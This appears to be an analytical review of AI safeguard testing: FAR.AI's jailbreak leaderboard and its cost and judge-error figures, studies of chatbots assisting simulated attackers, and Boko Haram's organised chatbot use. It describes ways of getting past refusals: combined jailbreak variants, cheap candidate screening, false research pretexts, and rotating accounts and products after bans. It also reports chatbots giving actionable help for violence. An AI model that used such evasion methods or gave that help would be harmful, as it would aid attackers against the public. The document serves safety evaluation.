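| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average spending per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the hand-built variants worked on Grok 4.5, so someone with the red teamer's experience would hardly need to search for a way in. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two columns together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Two of these variants can differ in a single component, so the figures do not mean that Grok has 448 separate weaknesses.

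Expertise mostly strengthened attacks where random search had already found weaknesses. Across the ten combinations of the two weak models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert variants had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use a cheap automated search to learn a good deal about where its model is weak.

Random search found universal jailbreaks for both weak models in every domain except biology. None of the expert variants was universal in biology on Grok 4.5 either, although ten had been on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number of universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3, and random search found more on it overall. SpaceXAI seems to have fixed biology but not the other four domains. By contrast, the team found no universal jailbreaks on the previous Claude and GPT models (Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5).

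Outer filters probably explain the result in biology, where both weak models had one. When the team sent the requests without a jailbreak, Google's system rejected at least 97% of the biology requests before Gemini generated anything, but less than 3% in any other domain. Grok's system rejected more than 80% in biology, about 39% in chemistry and very few elsewhere. Other defences can also work. OpenAI's system rejected less than 3% of chemistry requests at this stage, yet the team found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry, so its refusal training or later checks must have stopped the attacks.

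### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

If testing one candidate costs c dollars and a share p of candidates work, someone who tests them in random order needs 1/p tests on average to find one that works. The expected cost is therefore c/p dollars.

FAR.AI's headline costs are total spending divided by the number of finds, which equals the cost per candidate divided by p, the share of candidates that are finds. For Grok 4.5, 63 finds at $58 each come to about $3,650, or $3.65 for each of the 1,000 candidates, and $3.65 divided by 0.063 is $58. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost per candidate is about $5.00, and $5.00 divided by 0.018 is $278. Most of the difference in cost per find between the two models therefore comes from p.

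Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker may need only one jailbreak, so they also make a second, more elaborate cost estimate. It assumes that the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tries each remaining candidate on 103 requests, enough to distinguish with reasonable confidence between a technique that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. In chemistry on Grok 4.5, for example, the first screen lowers the estimated cost from $719 to $102.

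The second estimate also corrects for redundancy. If ten successful variants all depend on the same technique, they represent something closer to one weakness than to ten. The team measures the overlap between two variants, ρ, as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any technique that every candidate contains. It also gives each variant a weight w, its chance of passing both the screen and the longer test. The effective number of successes is

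N = (Σ wᵥ)² / Σ wᵤwᵥρᵤᵥ

where the lower sum runs over all pairs, including each variant paired with itself. With ten equally weighted variants that share nothing, N is 100/10, or 10. If every pair overlaps by half, N is 100/(10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8. The estimated cost then rises by a factor of 10/1.8, or 5.5.

This correction is debatable. Someone who draws at random from FAR.AI's pool will find the first success equally soon whether or not the ten successes are near-copies. The correction makes more sense for an attacker who builds a different pool, which might not include the technique that all ten share.

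The second estimate gives these costs under random search:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

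Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok was jailbroken. The post also claims that an attack developed for $58 drew harmful information "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support this, because $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no jailbreak was universal in biology.

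FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap needs a similar qualification, because it compares $58 from the first method with $14,200 from the second. If we use the second method for both, Grok's median domain costs $164, and the gap is at least 87-fold.

The $14,200 is a lower bound because no variant worked. As with the clean record in Anthropic's bounty, 1,000 failures only limit how common successes can be. If more than about 0.3% of all possible variants worked, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing 1,000 failures, so we can be fairly confident that the share that works on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is below that. Dividing the cost per candidate by 0.3% gives the minimum cost. The test can't give a maximum cost, because the share that works might be zero.

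In a space of more than 100 million variants, a share of 0.3% would mean over 300,000 working jailbreaks. The failure of all 500 expert variants is better evidence that the two strong models resist jailbreaks, because on Grok such variants succeeded about twelve times as often as random ones. The $14,200 figure is also rough, since it is the same for every model and domain without a success, even though the models cost different amounts to query.

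Both methods count only the provider's fees, not the attacker's time or the risk of losing an account, and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone who screened 16 candidates on eight requests each, then tested one survivor on 103, would send more than 200 requests about weapons or hacking, which a company with good account review might notice.

### Errors by the automated judges

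FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, too many for people to read every answer. Three automated judges, all built on a small OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 1. An answer had to score at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for the share of the expected harmful content it contained.

To check the judges, FAR.AI's red teamers labelled 600 answers themselves. They were not weapons specialists, so they judged whether an answer was specific and usable, without testing whether it was correct. They found 246 real jailbreaks. The judges had missed 58 of these, a false-negative rate of 23.6%, and had wrongly counted eight of the other 354 answers as jailbreaks, a false-positive rate of 2.3%.

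Let t be the true success rate of an attack. The judges pass 76.4% of the real successes and 2.3% of the failures, so the rate they report is

0.764t + 0.023(1 − t)

If the judges report a 20% success rate, the true rate t is (0.20 − 0.023)/0.741, or about 24%. The true rate is higher because the judges miss more successes than they falsely report.

The correction depends on those error rates, which vary by domain. In biology, the judges missed a third of the real jailbreaks and never counted a failed attempt as a success, so a reported rate of 20% would mean 30%. In chemistry, they missed 19% of real jailbreaks and counted 7.6% of failed attempts as successes, so 20% would mean about 17%. The team also checked the judges on older models, and the sample included only one of the four models in the final ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the extremes, the formula gives impossible results, turning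 a reported 1% into a negative rate and a reported 80% into 105%.

A more serious problem is how the team chose the answers to check. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini, it took roughly equal numbers of answers that the judges had passed and rejected. When an attack rarely succeeds, the judges reject far more than half of the answers, and any jailbreaks they missed are among those. In this part of the sample, 58 of the 206 rejected answers (28%) and 188 of the 194 passed answers (97%) were real jailbreaks. If those proportions held in a run where the judges passed 20% of answers, the true success rate would be 0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.28, or about 42%. They may not hold, since many rejected answers in another run could be plain refusals, but 24% could still be far too low.

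The team then rechecked the 84 answers on which people and judges had disagreed. This reduced the false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Rechecking only disagreements tends to make judges look better, because it doesn't correct mistakes that people and judges both made.

These errors matter most where the test found no universal jailbreaks in biology, and they make that result weaker than it looks. If the judges miss a third of real successes, a jailbreak that works every time will score about 67% on average and fail the 75% test. Ten variants did pass in biology on Grok 4.3, so the judges must miss fewer successes with some techniques than with others. The outer filters are still a good independent reason to think biology was better protected.

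The ranking is much more reliable. Grok and Gemini already came last, and counting the jailbreaks the judges missed would only make them look weaker. For the two strong developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, the red teamers read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks after the recheck. If the judges had missed many successes on those models, some should have appeared in the samples.

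### Attacks that adapt

All 1,500 attacks were static. Some variants included a second message, but its wording was fixed before the model replied. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they require a separate search against each model, which would have been too expensive for so many requests. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the team deliberately didn't set the hardest possible test.

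A static test can rank models in the wrong order. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a comparison of 15 models by Cisco, a network equipment company. Single-message attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models a low single-digit percentage of the time, but attacks that adapted over a conversation succeeded between 11% and 16% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did rather badly on single messages but had the lowest attack success rate of all the models against adaptive attacks, about 8%.

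Judging by Cisco's results, adaptive attacks would probably not reverse FAR.AI's main finding. Google's and xAI's models also did much worse than Anthropic's under adaptive attack, and GPT-5.4 fell in between, at nearly 25%. But those results give little reason to treat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as equals just because both scored zero in FAR.AI's test. Adaptive attacks can defeat stronger defences than FAR.AI's static attacks did, and Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that they have succeeded on every frontier model his team has attacked, though with increasing effort.

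FAR.AI's settings mostly favoured the models' safeguards. Models are usually harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, and FAR.AI ran most of them at or near their highest reasoning level. Cisco found that switching reasoning on roughly halved the success rate of adaptive attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. Someone using a faster, cheaper setting may therefore face weaker safeguards than FAR.AI did. The test covered only written answers to chat requests, so the ranking does not apply to agents.

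FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release, and the July results already describe old models. Two leaderboards from the security vendor F5 show how quickly positions can change. In F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), Claude Fable 5 came first and Grok 4.5 last, which agrees with FAR.AI's results. The newer Grok 4.7 ranks third on a later board, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5 uses its own tests, so this doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's.

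*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, measures newer models on single messages and longer conversations. In November 2026, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chances were 5.7% and 6.2%. Google's model was still the weaker one, but the safeguards for biological weapons were no longer stronger than those for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance per attempt would give an attacker about a 52% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts. One success is far less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates cannot be compared with FAR.AI's counts.

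### Whether a jailbroken model still gives good answers

FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were correct. This would matter less if jailbreaks reliably made a model's answers worse, because attackers would then get confident but wrong instructions.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues called this damage the "jailbreak tax" in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Weapon instructions are hard to grade safely, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. With some jailbreaks, accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Anthropic later tested disguised requests on Claude Opus 4 and also found a large loss.

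Zhu, Wang and colleagues instead found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) that the tax disappears as models become more capable. The two findings are compatible. A disguised request is harder to answer because the model must also decode or reinterpret it, and a stronger model can do both with less loss of quality. If so, the tax gives the public the least protection against misuse of the most capable models, which could be the most useful to an attacker.

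Even with the 2026 finding, FAR.AI's counts don't measure danger, because FAR.AI also did not measure uplift, meaning how much any of these jailbreaks would help someone build a weapon. Timm and colleagues reply that differences in answer quality are unlikely to close a gap between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none, which is a good defence of the ranking.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has proposed a way to score this for cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft rates a jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds beyond what attackers can already get elsewhere. It also rates how widely the jailbreak works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find, but added capability counts most. A technique that works on every request in FAR.AI's cyber set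 could therefore score zero for added capability if existing tools provide the same capability.

### A minimum standard and the weakest provider

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, sets a deliberately low requirement. No technique on its list, and no easily found combination of those techniques, should reliably get a model to give usable help with CBRNE weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail, which shows that they lack protection that competitors already provide. A model that passes may still be insecure, since the list leaves out adaptive attacks and many other methods.

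The argument for the standard is that it is feasible. Nobody knows exactly how secure a model must be, but developers can hardly call these defences impractical when other companies have described them publicly and use them in commercial products. This seems right for large developers but is less clear for smaller ones, since Timm and colleagues credit the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

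A developer might also meet the standard by training its model on combinations of these 67 techniques, without making it much better at resisting new ones. FAR.AI intends to revise the list, which should help if it does so often enough. The 75% threshold is also artificial. A technique that works 70% of the time does not count as a universal jailbreak, even though getting ten answers with it takes only about one more attempt on average than with a technique that works 75% of the time.

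The standard also doesn't penalise false refusals. Anthropic's system blocked all 360 requests before Claude Fable 5 generated any text. That is the right result for these requests, but a system that blocked every question about chemistry would do equally well. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also scores answers to harmless requests, with more weight on refusing harmful ones. If governments use a minimum standard in procurement, as FAR.AI suggests they might, it should score answers to harmless requests too.

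FAR.AI wants the standard to apply to every leading developer because attackers can choose their model. Against an attacker who does, the industry's safeguards are only as strong as those on the cheapest model to break that is good enough for the task. If Anthropic raised the cost of breaking Claude from $14,200 to $142,000, an attacker who could get the same help from Grok for $58 would not be affected.

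If the weakly protected model isn't good enough, because it makes more mistakes or lacks the relevant knowledge, strong safeguards on the better model still limit the help an attacker can get. Moving between companies also takes time and creates more chances for someone to notice, though less so if the attacker already knows which model to try. A public leaderboard gives that information to attackers as well as to customers and regulators. FAR.AI withheld the details of its successful attacks and showed its findings to the companies before publication, but the ranking is public.

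A weak provider also complicates the Frontier Model Forum's scale. If Grok already gives attackers some kind of help, a new jailbreak that gets the same help from Claude adds little capability and could score low. That may be a sensible way for Anthropic to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but if every company reasoned this way, each could treat its own weakness as minor because another company had the same one.

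## Tests without jailbreaks: the CCDH and Tech Against Terrorism studies

All of FAR.AI's attacks were attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Someone planning a violent attack may also simply ask a chatbot for help, and two nonprofits have tested how chatbots respond. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online harms, ran its test with the broadcaster CNN and published it in March 2026 as "Killer Apps". In July, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the results of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that covered 27 models. CCDH tested consumer products in conversations of several turns, while the benchmark used single questions and covered mostly open-weight models.

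### Ten chatbots in 18 scenarios

The CCDH and CNN researchers created accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. The supposed boy first asked questions that suggested a troubled state of mind, then about past attacks, and finally about places to target and weapons to use. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* explains that the researchers included these clues deliberately. Many of the final questions would be harmless from most people, so the study largely tested whether a chatbot's answers reflected the earlier questions.

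CCDH sorted 720 responses into three groups. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, reports that "actionable information" included references to weapons, guidance about locations and anything else judged capable of helping a violent user. A response did not need to contain full instructions to qualify. This standard is low, and it counts a school map the same as detailed advice on choosing a weapon.

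Most of the figures below come from CCDH's key findings, as reproduced in the blog post *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*.

| Product | Assisted | Refused | Discouraged the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | None | Not reliably |
| Meta AI | 97% | 3% at most | Not reliably |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek | More than half | Less than half | Occasionally |
| Gemini, Copilot, Character.AI, Replika | More than half | Less than half | Not reliably |
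| Snapchat's My AI | 46% at most | 54% | Not reliably |
| Claude | 31% | 68% | 76% |

CCDH's headline was that eight in ten chatbots typically assist people who are planning violence. That counts a product that helped 51% of the time the same as Perplexity, which helped every time. The figure also depends on My AI, which refused only slightly more than half the time, or 39 of 72 responses if CCDH divided them evenly among the products. A product that refused at random half the time would refuse at least that many in about 28% of such tests, so a repeat could easily have produced a headline of nine in ten. Khaleej Times' *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026) nevertheless lists My AI among the chatbots that "consistently refused".

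On average, the products assisted in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. With equal numbers of responses per product, Claude accounts for 7.6 of those 12 percentage points, and the other nine products discouraged violence in an average of about 5% of responses. Besides giving practical help, Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

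Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, says in The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* that the risk is "entirely preventable", and points to Claude as proof. Gizmodo describes a case in which Claude refused because of the pattern of the user's questions, which shows that a commercial product can use context. But Claude still assisted in almost a third of responses. CCDH did not run a comparison with harmless teenagers, such as an unhappy boy with a school project on assassinations. Without one, nobody can tell how often Claude's caution leads it to refuse harmless users.

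### The companies' replies

Meta said it took "immediate steps to fix the issue identified". Its statement doesn't describe the fix, which could be anything from retraining the model to blocking the kinds of wording the researchers had used. Microsoft also reported a fix, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI said it had introduced new models since the test. Google gave the fullest answer in The Star, saying that the researchers had tested an older model that no longer ran Gemini, and that in an internal review its current model had responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts.

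The point about dates is fair, since at least three months passed between the tests and the report, and chatbots change often. But Google reviewed its own product and published no responses for anyone to check. A newer model also may not be safer. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), CCDH told the New York City Council in October 2026 that it had found worse results from an OpenAI model the company had presented as safer.

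CCDH cited the "8 in 10" figure at the same hearing, about ten months after the tests. The figure describes products from late 2025, and only repeating the tests could show whether it still holds.

### A benchmark for terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, based in London, helps technology companies deal with terrorist material. It built the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark because government reviews of new models focus on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although most terrorists use simpler means. No law fills this gap. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that the EU's AI Office can compel developers to give it access to their models and fine them, but terrorism is not one of the specific AI risks it governs.

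The benchmark's designers listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them in English. They collected nearly 2,500 responses, roughly 92 per model, without asking follow-up questions or retrying after a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism calls the result a "deliberately conservative floor". That description is reasonable for any one model, since persistence usually gets an attacker further, but the average across all 27 models depends on which models the designers chose.

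About a third of the responses gave usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom. The only others that ranked as low were two models whose safeguards outsiders had removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

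The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms. Low refusal rates for knives and guns are partly defensible because cooks and hunters ask about the same things, but this defence is much weaker for improvised chemical weapons. The most likely explanation is that developers trained the models to refuse requests about the most recognisable threats, as Tech Against Terrorism suspects.

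### Hedged compliance and how the categories overlap

The models refused fully in 57% of responses. Another 15% were hedged compliance, in which the model gave a warning and then the content. Microsoft's Copilot did this in CCDH's test, saying it needed to be careful and then giving detailed advice about rifles.

Hedged compliance makes refusal rates unreliable. Counting every answer that opens with a refusal as a refusal would give a rate of 72%, but the person who asked can ignore a hedged answer's first sentence and use the rest. These may be the easiest failures for developers to fix, since the warning marks the answer as dangerous and an output filter could look for it.

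Each response gets separate grades for refusal and uplift, so an answer can comply and still be useless. The one-third of responses with usable uplift is therefore not a further category alongside the 57% and the 15%.

Full refusals and hedged answers make up 72% of responses, and the other 28% complied in whole or part without hedging. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that 32% of responses had usable content. If full refusals contained nothing useful, at least four percentage points of that 32% must come from hedged answers. This means that more than a quarter of the hedged answers, and possibly all of them, gave real help despite the warning.

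Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about CBRNE weapons that went beyond what the designers found in public sources. Some reports confuse the share of responses with the share of models. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, says that a third of the models gave helpful responses, which wrongly implies that the other two-thirds were safe.

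### What a stated purpose changes

The designers wrote their prompts in three versions with the same technical content. One stated a harmful purpose, one gave no particular purpose, and one said the user was a researcher. Compliance was 17% with the harmful purpose and 42% with the research purpose.

DW instead reports that 32% of queries produced usable information and that this "went up to 42%" when the researchers claimed a research purpose. But the 32% is the share of all responses that gave uplift, including responses to the research versions, while the 42% is the rate of compliance with the research versions alone. DW's comparison suggests an effect of ten percentage points, but the difference between the two stated purposes is 25 points.

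The averages are also a poor guide to how ordinary models behave, because they include the two stripped models, which comply with nearly everything whatever the user says. If every model answered the same number of prompts and the stripped models complied at the same rate in each version, the other 25 models would comply about 11% of the time with a harmful purpose and 38% with a research purpose. The request would then be more than three times as likely to succeed with a research purpose.

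But this comparison alone can't show which of the two statements makes the difference, and the press release doesn't report how often models comply with the neutral version, in which the user gives no reason. If that rate is about 40%, the research claim has almost no effect, and models are mainly reacting to the user's admission of a harmful purpose, as they should. If it is about 20%, the research claim gets users many answers that models would otherwise refuse to give.

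The other results allow only a rough guess at the neutral rate. If "compliance" means the 28% of responses that were neither refusals nor hedged, and each version made up a third of the prompts, the neutral rate would be 3 × 28 − 17 − 42, or 25%. The research claim would then account for most of the gap between 17% and 42%. If "compliance" also includes hedged answers, the same calculation gives 70%, and claiming to be a researcher would make models more cautious than neutral wording does. The first reading is easier to believe, and it agrees with Karne's finding that softer wording gets many more harmful requests answered.

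### Whether a model should act on a stated purpose

Anyone can falsely claim to be a researcher, which is the simplest kind of jailbreak. An admission of harmful intent is much better evidence of what a user wants to do, because hardly any honest user makes one.

Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a certain question is planning an attack. If every attacker claims to be a researcher and a fifth of the honest users do too, about one in 2,000 of those who make the claim is an attacker. The claim slightly raises the chance that a user is planning an attack, but almost everyone who makes it is honest. Now suppose that one attacker in ten admits to wanting to hurt people, and that one honest user in 100,000 writes something similar as a joke or for a story. About half of the people who write it are then attackers.

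So a model should treat an admission as a strong reason to refuse and give little weight to an unverified good purpose. By this standard, the 17% is the more damning of the two results, because refusing those requests would have done almost no harm to honest users.

If models ignored users' claims to be researchers, genuine researchers would get fewer answers. A researcher who now gets 42 answers to 100 questions would get 25, assuming models comply with 25% of neutral requests, which is a guess. This would also affect journalists, content moderators and people who do the same kind of work as Tech Against Terrorism. The benchmark doesn't measure this loss because it counts every compliant answer as a failure, including answers to someone who says they are a researcher.

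How much the loss matters depends on the subject. Very few researchers need a public chatbot to give them a working method for making an explosive, and a developer can check those few through a trusted-access programme. Many more people have good reasons to ask how extremist groups recruit or avoid detection. If a developer answers only those who can prove who they are, it shuts out students, novelists and anyone without an institution to vouch for them. It makes more sense to answer these questions, without operational detail, for people who give no sign of harmful intent, whether or not they offer a reason.

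CCDH's test shows the limits of relying on users to admit what they intend. Its researchers mostly let their intentions emerge over several questions, and the chatbots assisted about three-quarters of the time. That figure can't be compared directly with the benchmark's 17%, because the models and requests were different. Still, both results are consistent with safeguards responding much better to a stated purpose than to an implied one.

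### The search-engine objection

Google's spokesperson added that Gemini had given nothing "actionable" beyond what people can find in a library or on the open web. OpenAI makes a similar argument in court over the Florida State University shooting. If an attacker could have found the same facts elsewhere in a few minutes, a refusal would have changed very little, and blocking the facts would only inconvenience other people.

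Several terrorism researchers share part of this view. Rueben Dass, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that chatbots may get information to attackers faster but are unlikely to make their attacks more successful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI will mainly reinforce existing trends, such as attacks by individuals, rather than create new forms of terrorism.

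Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes to DW that "a determined person will eventually find most information", but argues that chatbots change how quickly and easily people find it, and how complete it is. He also thinks a chatbot that answers follow-up questions is worse than a manual because it can act as a coach. He may well be right, but a benchmark of single questions can't test that.

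The benchmark does test the claim about information. Its designers had a program search the web for what a competent person could find on the same question in a comparable time. Graders compared the results with the model's answer and counted only what the answer added as uplift. By this method, about a third of responses gave more than the search did. Nine models produced instructions, including for making explosives, that the designers judged technically accurate and usable.

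This is a good reply to the claim that chatbots only repeat what a quick search would find. It is less convincing as a measure of danger, because the result depends on how good the search is. The search program is itself an AI tool, and if it avoids dangerous pages or stops early, the model's answer will seem to add more than it does. If the program searches better than a typical teenager, the benchmark will understate what the model adds for that teenager.

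The time limit also affects what counts as uplift. Information that takes a week to find counts if the model supplies it in a minute. Saving that week could matter to someone acting on an impulse, who might otherwise lose interest or talk to someone, but it matters little to a person who has been preparing for a year.

The graders also compared texts, and nobody tried to use them. A better test has people attempt a task with and without the model, as OpenAI did with its quizzes on biological agents.

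Records of real plots can't settle the question either. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. ICCT has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but showing uplift would require evidence that an attacker would have failed, or done less harm, without one.

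The objection is stronger against CCDH's results, which have no comparison with a search engine. ChatGPT gave maps of high school campuses to a user who had shown an interest in school violence, but a school may publish such maps itself. Perplexity is built around web search, so its 100% probably includes many answers that only summarised public pages. The 75% average is therefore weak evidence of what chatbots add to an attacker's abilities.

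CCDH's study is better evidence of a different failure, which is that most of the chatbots rarely tried to discourage violence. If a boy tells a librarian that he is thinking about attacking his school and then asks for a map of it, the librarian shouldn't give it to him, even though he could find it at home. Withholding the map would hardly stop him, but the librarian could try to talk him out of the attack or get help. A chatbot can at least try to talk him out of it. The low rate of discouragement is the study's most important result, and the availability of the information elsewhere doesn't excuse it.

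### Who graded the tests

Both organisations wrote the questions, graded the answers and then campaigned on the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) cites "Killer Apps" in its petition *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, and it asked for donations in its October account of the findings. Tech Against Terrorism paid for its own benchmark and urges developers to use the benchmark's categories in their testing. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the companies that dispute them have larger interests at stake. But CCDH had to decide which answers were "actionable" and the benchmark's graders which were "usable", and strict and lenient graders could reach quite different totals. Gizmodo found CCDH's results worrying but limited in scope and statistical rigour.

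The benchmark's sample is also a problem. Of its 27 models, 23 were open-weight, and they ranged from small systems to large flagships. An average that weights them equally is a poor guide to what most people encounter, since most people use a few commercial chatbots. Without the two stripped models, the share of responses with usable uplift could fall from 32% to about 27%, if all the models answered the same number of prompts. The results for individual models are more useful than the average. Claude was safest in CCDH's test and joint safest in the benchmark, and this finding is more credible because the two tests were quite different.

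A newer benchmark shows how outside judges can help. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, tested 11 chatbots on whether they draw users towards violent extremism. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), Mackenzie Rice, who advises the foundation, says human evaluators disagreed about where harm begins, especially with users who may only be venting. A chatbot therefore failed a conversation only if a majority of judges failed it. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* says the project also compared AI judges with human ones and checked the grades against experts' ratings. Checking the grades for "actionable" and "usable" in the same way would show how much of CCDH's 75%, and of the earlier benchmark's third, depends on who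 did the grading.

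## Boko Haram's use of chatbots

In the CCDH and Tech Against Terrorism tests, researchers posed as attackers. For her report *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (2026), Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorism at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, questioned former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. Its insurgency began in 2009 and has killed more than 35,000 people, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*. The movement has two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and JAS. Former members of both told Juelich that their factions had used ordinary commercial chatbots to help them fight.

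### Whom Juelich interviewed, and when

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members. Few former members will talk about this subject. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, she attributes her access to almost a decade of work on the group and the trust she built in that time.

News reports disagree about the dates, apparently because some confuse when the interviews took place with the years the interviewees described. Premium Times, which reviewed the 93-page report, dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. The accounts cover 2023 and 2024, and only one person could describe 2025, according to an AFP story in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023–2024, with some in 2025, but these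 look like the years the accounts cover. Most of the evidence was therefore at least 18 months old when Juelich published it in July 2026.

### How the factions organised the work

The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the factions used these chatbots before, during and after attacks. They asked for help with weapons, explosives, planning and secrecy, and afterwards with working out what had gone wrong.

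Some of these requests were dual-use. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* points out that questions about vehicle repair or logistics would not conflict with a chatbot's safeguards. Questions about designing explosives should conflict with them. About ten of the 27 people spoke of using AI in connection with explosives, according to N1's *Kako teroristi koriste umjetnu inteligenciju za izgradnju bombi*, a Croatian summary of an Al Jazeera report.

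Foreign Islamic State operatives began training ISWAP in about 2023. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers also supplied laptops, encryption software and paid subscriptions. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that a former commander first saw OpenAI's logo at one of these workshops. JAS received its training through different jihadist contacts.

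Both factions then set up dedicated AI units of five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots, so they passed their questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who asked the chatbot and sent back an answer. The units also trained commanders and managed accounts on several services. When a chatbot refused, trained users could give a false reason for the request, ask the foreign trainers for help or try another product. If a company blocked an account, they moved to a new one.

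### Why a group is harder to stop

Most tests of safeguards model one person or one prompt. A group can make many more attempts, because a ban on one account doesn't end its work. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and the company bans an account after 20 attempts. One person with one account has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. A unit with ten accounts gets 200 attempts, so its chance is about 87%.

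A group also has to find each technique only once, because any member who finds a universal jailbreak can teach it to the rest. Anthropic's final classifier design withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack in its bounty programme. Twenty people working 40 hours a week would reach that total in just over two weeks. The comparison overstates Boko Haram's ability, since nobody has measured its units' skill and the bounty attracted people who were good at this work. But the foreign trainers gave the units a head start that a lone beginner would not have.

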